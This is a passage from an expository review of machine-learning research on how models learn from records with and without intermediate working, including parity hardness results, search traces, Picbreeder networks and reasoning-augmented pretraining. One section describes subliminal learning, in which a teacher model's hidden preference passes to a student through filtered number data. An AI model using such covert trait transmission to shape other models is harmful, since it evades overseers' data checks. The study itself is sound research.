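Wies and colleagues proved a gap of this kind for gradient training, using the task of finding the parity of a hidden set of bits in a string. The intermediate results were the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. A simple recurrent network trained with these results can reach any chosen accuracy in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Trained on answers alone, it does hardly better than chance for almost every hidden set unless the number of updates grows exponentially. This second result applies to full gradient descent, which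 uses all the data at every update. It doesn't apply to training on one example at a time from specially constructed starting weights, which can learn parities efficiently.

A polynomial-time method can learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided the training examples include the result of each elementary operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned from answers alone by any polynomial-time method.

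A very simple learner can be enough if the training examples show every intermediate step. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies a linear predictor, which chooses each token by a weighted sum over the tokens so far. This predictor can't compute even the parity of two bits in a single step. Yet Malach proves that for any function a computer can evaluate efficiently, some set of worked examples would teach it to the predictor. The steps must be small enough for a linear rule to follow, and someone has to supply them. Malach also shows that a more powerful predictor can use fewer written steps, but each step may then be much harder to learn. In the parity problem, letting the predictor combine k bits at once reduces the number of steps by a factor of k, but the difficulty of learning by gradient methods grows exponentially with k.

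Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, distinguish the number of examples a learner needs from the computing time it needs. They study predictors that, like a language model, apply the same rule at every step. In one family, the rule gives each of the last d bits a weight and writes 1 if the total passes a threshold. About d² examples are enough to learn to predict the final answers without seeing the intermediate steps, however many steps produced them. But if certain simple circuits are hard to learn, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time. When the examples include the intermediate steps, linear programming, a standard technique, can do it efficiently. The assumption about circuits follows from any one of several others, including the difficulty of factoring certain large numbers and of certain problems about lattices, so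 it could still hold if some of them proved false.

Showing the working can also reduce the number of examples needed. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that with the working shown, this number doesn't have to grow with the number of steps, T. With answers alone, it may stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules. In one of the families that need the most examples, each rule writes out a secret sequence of bits. A worked example reveals T bits, whereas an answer reveals one. Their proof also covers learning the whole working as well as the answer, which is the stricter task in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), where a single wrong token counts as failure.

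Hanneke and colleagues introduce their problem with a student of mathematics who sees either just a master's polished proofs or also the false starts and abandoned ideas behind them. Their theorem applies to more orderly reasoning, where a fixed rule produces every step, the record includes every step, and each question has one right answer. They point out that proving theorems doesn't meet the last condition, because a theorem can have many valid proofs.

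A learner may need to see intermediate steps to acquire a skill that it can later use without them. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified transformer learns a hidden parity from examples that show the steps. Training then removes the steps, and the finished model gives the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for networks with several layers. A new network trained only on such a model's answers would face the original problem again, because they are the same answers that were too hard to learn from at the start. Human experts' work may have the same limitation. A mathematician who no longer writes out certain steps can publish correct work that a beginner can't learn from.

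### Records that keep only what worked

Published solutions usually contain steps, but only the successful ones. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) gives the example of proving that a² + b² = 6c² has no solution in positive whole numbers when no two of them share a factor. The right-hand side is even, so one might start with remainders on division by 2. That doesn't rule out a solution, because a and b could both be odd. Division by 3 works because the right-hand side is also divisible by 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so a² + b² is divisible by 3 only if a and b both are, and then they share a factor. A textbook would print the argument with 3 and leave out the attempt with 2, so a student would learn why 3 works but not how to recover from a bad first choice.

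Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think the theorems of Malach and of Joshi's group assume too much. Those theorems require a single rule that predicts every token of the working exactly, but people phrase the same step in many ways and often can't tell which of several steps will succeed. The two also remark that anyone with a full trace of an efficient algorithm usually has the algorithm already.

They propose two weaker conditions. The learner must produce a correct next step with some fixed probability, such as one in four. After following a wrong path for long enough, it must also be able to return to the last point from which a solution was still possible. They also assume that it has a checker that recognises valid solutions. They prove that, under these conditions, an algorithm called the Diligent Learner can learn from successful paths alone, because it makes its own failed attempts and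 backs out of them.

Suppose a proof has 20 steps. A learner that gets each step right a quarter of the time and never backtracks will succeed about once in 10¹² attempts. If it can return to its last correct step, it needs about four tries per step, or 80 in total, although a wrong try may continue for some time before it visibly fails. On this account, a system can make its own failed attempts in place of those that people never recorded, as long as something can check its results. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) has since presented a method for training language models under these conditions.

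A single gap in the written steps can be enough to make plain imitation fail. In another example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the first written step is the parity of a large hidden set, and each later step combines the previous one with one more bit. The model soon learns the later steps, because the training record always supplies a correct first step. When the model works alone, it has to guess the first step, gets it wrong about half the time, and carries the mistake through to the answer. A learner with a checker could go back and try the other value.

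The human record has many authors, which can also make it harder to learn from. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two thinkers who always reach the same correct answers by different steps, and who each show their working for only some of the questions. Either thinker's method would be easy to learn if that thinker had shown working for every question. When the questions are divided between the two, learning to give the right answer can be as hard as solving problems that cryptographers rely on, even if every example is labelled with the thinker's name. The learner can imitate each thinker on the kind of question that thinker answered, but it may have no feasible way to tell which kind a new question is. It can still give one answer by each method, and one of the two will probably be right. Learning also becomes feasible if the learner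 can choose which thinker to question as it goes along, which a fixed record doesn't allow.

### What the expert saw

The record may also omit something that the expert could see. Suppose half of a doctor's feverish patients have a rash and need drug A, while the other half have no rash and need drug B. The right drug cures nine patients in ten and the wrong one cures one in ten. The doctor sees whether each patient has a rash, so she always picks the right drug, and she repeats it if the first course fails. She writes down the fever, the drug and the outcome, but not the rash.

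A model trained on these notes learns that the doctor prescribes each drug half the time, and that 90% of patients recover on the first course. If it then treats patients itself, it will in effect choose the first drug at random. When it picks A, it predicts a 90% chance of recovery, though the true chance is 50%, because it treats its own choice as evidence of a rash. If the patient stays ill, it prescribes A again, as the doctor always did. Someone who remembered that the first choice was random would conclude that the failure had cut the chance of a rash from 50% to 10%, and would switch to B.

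*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions. The remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the patient, and to learn only from what happens afterwards. The notes alone don't show that the model needs to do this, because they would look the same if both drugs cured 90% of everyone with a fever and the doctor picked at random. More notes of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would more computing power. A record of the rash would help, as would a doctor who could say what she would have prescribed for the model's own patients. Delusions don't arise if the expert had no hidden information, and *Shaking the foundations* expects them to make little difference in many fields.

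### From theorems to ordinary text

The hardness theorems are worst-case results. They show that no fast method can learn every function in a large family, which leaves open how hard a typical subject is. Parity is an extreme example because knowing 19 of the 20 positions helps no more than knowing none. In most subjects partial knowledge is useful. Someone who knows half of French grammar will get many sentences right, so gradient training has something to improve on.

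Ordinary text also contains some working, such as Feynman's lecture and the worked examples in textbooks. Finished answers to easy questions can also serve as the working for harder ones. Suppose 20 authors publish only answers, without any steps. The first gives the parity of the first hidden position, the second gives the parity of the first two, and so on up to 20. A learner can find the first position from the first author's answers, then look for the one further position that explains the second author's answers, and continue until it has all 20. Scientific papers often build on one another like this, as when a paper by Dirac, itself a finished output, led Feynman to his formulation.

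The positive theorems don't show that such scattered working is enough. Most of them assume the record includes every step in a form the learner can follow, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number of intermediate results would help similarly. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how much partial working helps.

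## Small networks with the same outputs and different internal structure

A complete record of what a system does may not show how it works inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved over many generations as people bred pictures for fun, and the other learned to reproduce the finished skull from its pixels. Their neurons do very different things, and changing a weight alters the two skulls in very different ways.

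### Breeding a skull

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016, let visitors breed pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more, and the site made the next 15 by mutating the networks that generated the chosen pictures. Anyone could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. The site set no goal, so a visitor whose picture of an egg started to look like a teapot could switch to breeding teapots.

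Each picture has its own network, which takes in a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position draws the picture, so the picture shows how the network responds to every input it can receive. A single neuron can be mapped the same way, by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there. Nobody could do this for a language model, because there are far too many possible texts.

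An algorithm called NEAT mutated the networks. It starts with very small networks, changes their weights, and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, so a late network can still contain much of what its ancestors computed. It also sets the function each neuron applies. One option is a bell curve centred on zero, which has the same value at x = 0.4 as at x = −0.4. If a later neuron gets all its horizontal information from that curve, its output will have left-right symmetry too.

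### Learning the finished picture

Kumar and colleagues wanted to reproduce the skull from the picture alone using gradient descent, the usual training method. They first tried training a network with the evolved network's wiring and random starting weights, but all three attempts failed. That wiring is sparse and irregular, and some connections skip layers. In a standard network, each neuron sends its output to every neuron in the next layer and to no others. So they converted the evolved network to the standard form by sorting its neurons into layers and, wherever a connection skipped layers, adding neurons that pass the value on unchanged. The converted network performs exactly the same calculation as the original.

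They then took a network with the same layers and kinds of neuron as the converted network, gave it random weights, and successfully trained it for 100,000 steps to match all 65,536 pixels of the skull. The converted network shows that an orderly solution was possible with this layout, but gradient descent found a different one.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final output, and the neurons form a patchwork of fine detail that looks nothing like a skull.

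Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, a *unified factored representation*, which has one function for each ability and keeps different abilities separate.

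For example, suppose g(u) draws a small dark spot where u = 0. A network could draw two eyes with either g(|x| − 0.4) or g(x − 0.4) + g(x + 0.4), and the pictures would be the same. In the first formula, changing 0.4 to 0.5 moves both eyes further apart. In the second, changing one 0.4 to 0.5 moves only one eye, and the face is lopsided until you change the other number too.

Kumar and colleagues tested for this difference with weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swings the stem. In the trained skull, almost every sweep broke the symmetry and distorted the picture into something meaningless.

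The two skull networks produce different images when their weights change, much as Feynman's two theories with the same predictions lead to different ideas when someone modifies them. Kumar and colleagues argue that learning moves through nearby weight settings, so a network should learn a new face more easily if those settings produce plausible faces than if they produce broken images. They expect fracture to do the most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, where there are too few examples to make up for it. But a sweep changes one weight, while training changes all of them together to lower the loss, so training might reach a new face easily from either network. A more direct test would be to train both networks on a second face and count the steps each one needs.

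They also ruled out some simpler explanations. The disorder persisted in networks with only the most common kind of neuron, and a butterfly and an apple gave the same result as the skull. In case individual neurons were the wrong units to look at, the researchers also examined combinations of neurons and varied the weights in random directions, but the trained network still looked disordered.

### What else differed

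The evolved skull's features developed in a different order. Symmetry appeared in its ancestry between the 20th and 36th generations, and something like a face came before anything like a skull. Kumar and colleagues think this explains much of the difference, because the skull inherited its symmetry. They contrast it with a language model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic, so the model may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus alone before it learns to add in general.

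Several other things varied along with the order. The evolved network was sparsely wired and grew from a tiny one, while the trained network had its full size from the start. People also chose the evolved network's ancestors, and people tend to like symmetry. Any of these differences alone might have produced the orderly structure.

In an older experiment, researchers ran NEAT without human visitors to choose images and gave it finished Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that growing from a small network isn't enough to keep a network orderly when the search has a fixed target. However, size is only weak evidence that a network is fractured.

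Another weakness is that Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures out of thousands. They printed sweeps that showed both methods at their best, although they released all the others and say the printed ones are representative. An earlier survey of Picbreeder networks, by two of the same researchers and Joost Huizinga, found that orderly networks were common. A bigger difference from a language model is that the trained network saw only one picture, so it could not learn what faces have in common.

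### Testing the wiring

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved skull network's wiring in its converted form, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. The neurons became partly organised and tended strongly towards left-right symmetry, but the result depended on the training settings and never matched the original. Some of the order therefore comes from the wiring. Evolution produced that wiring, so the retrained network still depended on part of the skull's evolutionary history.

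They next looked for a way to get suitable wiring without any ancestors. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts from an ordinary fully connected network. When two neurons in a layer respond similarly across the picture, it deletes one, retrains the network, and repeats. This cut the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343.

To score a network, Do and colleagues shifted each of its weights in turn by 0.5 and used a small image-reading AI model to compare the pictures before and after each shift. The score is the share of weights that pass this test.

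| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three established pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Adam optimiser | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon optimiser | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon with more internal steps | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved original | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The researchers report that similarity-based pruning was the only pruning method to score above zero, so the top scores must belong to the evolved originals. Even the best pruned networks reached only 29% to 42% of the originals' scores. The three established pruning methods left about as many weights as similarity-based pruning, so which connections remain matters more than how many. Optimisers (the rules that turn the loss into changes to the weights) that fitted the picture more closely also gave higher scores.

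The exact meaning of a high score is unclear. According to the paper's main text, a weight passes if the judge answers "Yes" because the picture still shows the same object, but in the printed instructions the judge is told to answer "Yes" if the meaning has changed. However, the pictures of the neurons support the ranking.

Depth also mattered. The skull network was most orderly with 12 layers, and the order disappeared at 11 and 13. The best depth varied between pictures, and Do and colleagues try to predict it from how well the image file compresses. Their prediction is usually within six layers of the best depth, which leaves 13 depths to try, and missing by one layer can be enough to lose the order.

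They explain the narrow range by counting solutions. Many settings of the weights produce the same picture, and as the network grows, the orderly ones become a tiny fraction of the total. This is plausible, but the details are weak. They say that almost every solution is orderly at the ideal size, yet their own formula implies that at most 0.26% are orderly for a picture with three parts.

Do and colleagues also trained one network to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple, and it was fractured even after pruning. This is weak evidence against the idea that more examples alone will make a network orderly, because the three pictures are unrelated, while Kumar and colleagues had imagined training on trillions of skulls, which share a structure.

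### Replacing the people

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had AI models choose the parent pictures. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model started from a published picture or from scratch, chose parents for 20 generations and published one result. Each run had 2,000 sessions.

The models bred duller collections than people did. They kept returning to favourites and published dozens of near-copies. One human line of descent went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a comparable AI line passed through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament before reaching a car. Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised the variety of their pictures to about the human level by the researchers' measures, but 10% to 20% of these collections consisted of noisy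 patterns that depicted nothing.

The AI-bred collections included a skull, rougher than the human-bred one. When Earle and colleagues swept its network's weights, the picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, unlike the picture from the network that Kumar and colleagues had trained by gradient descent. But sweeping a weight never opened the mouth or made an eye wink. The AI-bred network was therefore more orderly than the trained network but less orderly than the human-bred one.

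This is a single network, and its skull differs from the other two. It also grew through NEAT, so its order could come from that growth just as well as from the choice of parents. The experiment also doesn't show that people are unnecessary, because the models had been trained on human pictures and text and were instructed to breed images of familiar objects, whereas Picbreeder's visitors could breed whatever they liked.

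### Adding a loss

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues got more regular structure without any breeding. The team included Stanley, a co-creator of Picbreeder who also worked on the original skull comparison. They added an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it, and applied it to the activations of the main network's neurons. Training rewards the main network both for doing its task and for having activations that the autoencoder can rebuild. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones. For example, half of a symmetrical picture is enough to reconstruct the rest.

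Sheppard and colleagues trained two networks to draw a butterfly, one with the added loss and one without it. The drawings were nearly identical, but the neurons in the network trained with the added loss followed the butterfly's symmetry much better.

They also tested whether the added loss helps a network learn division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap around to 0 at 97. For example, 3 ÷ 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 is 100, which wraps around to 3. They trained a small transformer on some of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. Without the added loss, one transformer got at least 99% of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but needed about 79,000 steps to do as well on problems it hadn't seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

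With the added loss, the median transformer over eight runs reached that point in about one-twelfth as many steps. Both groups used weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. Without weight decay in either group, the reduction was more than a hundredfold. These figures come from the fastest version of the method and don't count the training of the autoencoder. Still, the speed-up is a measured gain in learning, so it is stronger evidence that internal structure matters than any picture of neurons.

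### Unnecessary or only replaceable?

The butterfly network trained with the added loss had no ancestors, yet it came out much more regular. So at least some of the order doesn't depend on an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, which Kumar and colleagues had suggested orderly networks might require.

*Replaceable* describes this better than *unnecessary*, because something still had to favour regular patterns. Visitors' taste partly did so on Picbreeder, and the autoencoder did so in the later experiment. Sheppard and colleagues also got the idea from the regularity of Picbreeder's networks. They knew what to copy because they could inspect the evolved neurons and see what was special about them. Nobody can inspect Feynman's education in the same way to find out which parts mattered.

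An orderly network may also contain information that the finished picture doesn't. A still picture of a skull doesn't show that jaws open. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed description might therefore have no separate control for the mouth, yet the human-bred network had one. It may have gained that control through the many variations its ancestors went through. If so, a loss that rewards only compression could produce a symmetrical skull whose mouth can't be opened separately.

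### Are large models fractured?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, partly because of odd failures. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. A 2025 OpenAI image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. They infer that each system had separate procedures for what should have been one ability.

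GPT-4 got the sums right, but Kumar and colleagues reply that it may have learned either one general method or just separate methods that cover more cases. This is fair, since the network trained to draw the skull also looks perfect when judged by its output alone. But if failures count as evidence of fracture and successes don't count against it, behaviour can't settle the question and researchers have to look inside the models.

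Some of the mechanisms researchers find inside trained networks are untidy. A transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello learned to keep track of the board partly with narrow rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just moved on a particular square and two neighbouring squares are occupied. One of Anthropic's Claude models adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating roughly what numbers of about that size add up to.

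Other findings suggest more order. The helix that Claude uses to count characters is a compact method that works for many different lengths. Vision models keep a rabbit's ears and face in separate places within a small shared space, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on a podcast with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that larger networks with more data learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts if training covers the range of tasks well enough. When this works, a weighted sum of neuron activations is enough to identify the parts of a task. But coverage may still be inadequate at the frontiers, where examples are few.

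Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if one treats positive and negative activations separately. Many researchers believe instead that a typical neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. The estimate is good evidence against severe entanglement, at least in that model. It is weaker evidence against fracture, because a network could have one neuron for adding pencils and another for adding chickens, and both would count as clean. Sheppard and colleagues similarly criticize most research of this kind for describing what networks contain without judging whether they represent the subject well.

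The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that whole models come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. For example, if a vision model places pictures of cats closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of cars, a language model will tend to arrange the matching captions in the same way. If models converge, their representations probably reflect something real about the world. However, two networks could agree about which things are alike but work it out differently, just as the two skull networks compute the same pixel colours in different ways.

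Large models may well be fractured in some places and orderly in others. No one has measured how much fracturing limits them, and AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026, whatever their internal structure.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The skull experiments show that a network can copy another's outputs without copying its internal structure. But sometimes a student model learns more from a teacher than the outputs appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

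The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different models, but it did appear between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which seem to have started from the same weights. The researchers also tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only to match three of the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. The student could then recognise more than half of real digits, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

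Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output in the student's training data changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the results:

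Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. So whatever data the student copies, even noise, its overall step can't point away from the teacher's change, although individual weights may move in the direction opposite to the teacher's.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose only the product ab is recorded, while a alone controls another trait. The teacher starts with both weights at 1, and training raises its a to 1.1, so the product also becomes 1.1. A student that starts at the same point and learns to match the product will raise both weights to about 1.05. It picks up about half of the change in the hidden trait, even though that trait was never in its data. A student that starts with both weights at −1 also has a product of 1, but learning to match 1.1 moves both weights to about −1.05, so its hidden trait moves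 away from the teacher's.

The theorem guarantees the direction of only one small step, but the experiments show that the effect can survive much longer training. The effect can't help a language model learn from human authors, because the two don't start from the same weights. A model trained on Feynman's papers can pick up his habit of thinking about whole paths only as far as the papers reveal it.

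## Language models trained with and without the working

The theorems on intermediate steps suggest that a model should learn much more easily from a record that includes the working. Researchers have tested this by training language models on the same kinds of problem with and without the steps that led to the answers. The working often helps, but models also copy bad habits from it, and a small model may learn little from working that is too advanced for it.

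### One hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave models a puzzle that is easy to solve backwards. Several paths lead outward from a starting point, and only one ends at the goal. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of links, and has to write out the right path.

Suppose the links are 7→25, 25→9, 9→18, 7→12, 12→31 and 31→4, and the model has to get from 7 to 18. Only 9 leads to 18, only 25 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 25, so the answer is 7, 25, 9, 18. Someone who starts at 7 can't tell whether to go to 25 or 12 without following the links further.

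In next-token training, the model predicts each number after seeing the correct path up to that point. To predict 9, it only has to find the link that begins with 25, which it has already seen, and copy the other end. It can get 18 the same way. Once it has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing from the later numbers about how to reach a goal. Only the choice of 25 over 12 still requires working back from 18. Learning that whole procedure from one number is hard for the same reason that learning a hidden parity is.

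Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 of these puzzles until they got every training example right. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did about as well as picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network. When made to start down a random path, most models followed it to its end almost every time, even if it didn't lead to the goal.

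The models did far better when the training answers were reversed, as in 18, 9, 25, 7. A person would work out the numbers in this order, so the reversed answer also serves as the working. In another version, the researchers hid the correct path during training, so the model had to predict every number from the links alone. This was usually too hard, but it worked on some of the easier puzzles, where the model learned the later numbers first.

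The information needed to solve the puzzle was therefore in the answers, and the models failed to learn it because of the order of the numbers and the method of training. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that stories cause similar trouble. A novelist may invent a backstory to make the ending work, but a model that has already seen the backstory can predict the ending without learning to plan. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how the puzzle became a counterexample to the view that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. The puzzle refutes that view, but it doesn't show how often ordinary text has the same problem.

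### Searches with the dead ends left in

In the number game Countdown, a player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which a program has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. It first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but it must also use the 3, which gives 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. Then it tries 2 + 3 = 5, and 5 + 5 = 10. The finished solution contains only the last two sums.

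Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained two networks of the same design on puzzles that involve combining four numbers to reach a target. One was trained on 500,000 correct solutions. The other was trained on 500,000 searches by simple programs, including the dead ends, and only 57% of these searches reached the target. The network trained on searches solved 51% of new puzzles, while the one trained on solutions solved 26%.

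The written searches also left out some of the working. The programs used a rough measure of how promising each position was, but Gandhi and colleagues did not include it in the text, so the network's training data showed which option a program tried next but not why.

In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did a similar experiment with mazes and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Their records came from A-star, a standard method for finding shortest paths. In the mazes, networks trained on A-star's searches found the best route more often than larger networks trained on solutions alone, even with a tenth as many training examples. With enough examples, the solution-only networks largely caught up. In Sokoban the difference was smaller. A search-trained network with 175 million weights found the best solution to 93.2% of puzzles, compared with 92.2%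 for a solution-only network with 757 million weights.

Both teams then trained their networks further on the networks' own attempts, which were tested for success, and the networks surpassed the programs they had copied. Lehnert and colleagues had a network search for a solution to each training puzzle 32 times, then trained it on the shortest search that ended in an optimal solution. After three rounds, the network's searches were about 27% shorter than A-star's. Gandhi and colleagues' improved networks solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the original programs could solve.

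### The cost of copying a search

A network trained on searches writes much more than one trained on solutions, so it does more computing for each puzzle. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of network the same amount of computing. The search-trained network used it for one long search, while the solution-only network used it for many short attempts. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right, which is reasonable for Countdown because anyone can check an answer. A network with a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time.

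On this test, the solution-only network did better at Countdown. The search-trained network had copied the behavior of the program it learned from, and tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles. Of the puzzles the solution-only network could solve, it solved most within ten attempts. Making the search-trained network larger didn't help, because it was already close to the program's 57% success rate, but the solution-only network kept improving with size.

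Training on written searches also made the network write out steps that it could have done internally. When Qin and colleagues left one step out of each search in the training data, the network did about as well as the one trained only on solutions.

In Sudoku, by contrast, the search-trained network did better. The researchers used hard puzzles with only about 20 of the 81 squares filled in, so a solution takes many more steps than in Countdown. Their source program also solved about 97% of the test puzzles, so it was a much better example to copy. A record of working seems to be most useful when the problem takes many steps and the person or program that produced the record was good at searching.

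After reinforcement learning on the same Countdown puzzles, the search-trained network rose to nearly 70%, well above its source's 57%. The solution-only network solved just over 40% of puzzles on the first attempt, but its attempts became so alike that making more helped little. Recorded working may therefore be more useful as a starting point for practice than as a method to imitate. All of this evidence comes from small networks and games whose answers are easy to check.

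### Writing in the missing working

A language model can generate reasoning that might connect one passage to the next, even though the abandoned drafts behind most text can't be recovered. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to do this for mathematical web pages. Given a few sentences and the text before them, it wrote the background knowledge and reasoning steps that might have led to those sentences. The researchers then continued training a small language model on the pages and the generated reasoning together.

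Every version of the model received the same total amount of training, 8 billion tokens, and was tested on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training text | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% |
| 8 billion tokens of web pages, no repeats | 11.2% |
| Rewritten versions of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4% |
| The 480 million tokens with guessed thoughts | 25.4% |

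Training on the guessed thoughts helped more than training on nearly 17 times as much original text. But GPT-4o-mini was a much stronger model than the one being trained, so some of the gain came from copying its reasoning. Ruan and colleagues also separated the thoughts from the passages they explained and mixed them with unrelated passages. The score on MATH fell only to 22.4%, though on easier word problems it fell from 33.6% to 20.2%. Much of the gain on MATH therefore came from training on a lot of explicit reasoning, whether or not it explained the text beside it.

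A model can also write the thoughts for its own training. Ruan and colleagues began with a small set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts and then let their model write four candidates, Z, for each passage, X. They picked one at random, with chances in proportion to this weight:

w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

Here p(Z) is the probability of the thought before the model sees the passage, p(X | Z) is the probability of the passage given the thought, and q(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes the thought after seeing the passage. If two thoughts have the same p(Z) and q(Z | X), but one makes the passage five times as likely, the model is five times as likely to keep that thought. Training on the thoughts it kept made the model better at writing new ones, and its scores on MATH improved for at least three rounds.

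In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler method on a larger scale. They asked an existing model to imitate an expert thinking through a document, then appended the result to the document. They trained two models from scratch, each with 8 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens apiece. The model trained on ordinary text averaged 26.2% on five tests, and the one trained on text with added thinking averaged 43.9%. They estimate that adding the thinking cut the training text needed to reach a given level of ability to a third. This estimate doesn't count the text used to train the model that wrote the thinking.

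The thinking came after each document, so it was closer to a reader's notes than to the author's working. In one comparison, training on notes from a weaker model, with 1.5 billion weights, gave higher scores on most tests than training on notes from a model with 7 billion.

### Rewarding a thought for its prediction

Other methods have the model reason before it predicts, then use the real text to score the reasoning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning and guesses the next token, and it gets a reward only if the guess is right. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the idea to the next segment of text.

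Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that can register partial progress. For a thought c written before the token xₜ, the reward is

r = log p(xₜ | earlier text, c) − log p̄(xₜ | earlier text)

where p̄ comes from a slightly older copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If the older copy gives the real next word a probability of 10%, and the thought raises this to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. A thought that makes the real word less likely gets a negative reward. No one has to mark the thought itself.

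A model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 36.0% on a set of mathematics and science tests after this training, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text. Ordinary training still led to lower scores with 35 times as much text, which took the same amount of computing as this method. The average of a 12-billion-weight model rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Later training reduced these advantages. On science questions, the larger model's lead over the version without this method shrank from about 23 points to about 6 after both had the same further training.

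In all these methods, the inferred working need not match what the author did. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward a thought only for helping to predict the text, so a model that used Kepler's law to predict Brahe's journal would get a high reward for a thought that Brahe never had. This helps a model meant to surpass the author, but it also means a model can get better at prediction without learning how the author made discoveries. For example, a plausible explanation of Feynman's path integrals could leave out the beer party and the years he spent on a wrong idea.

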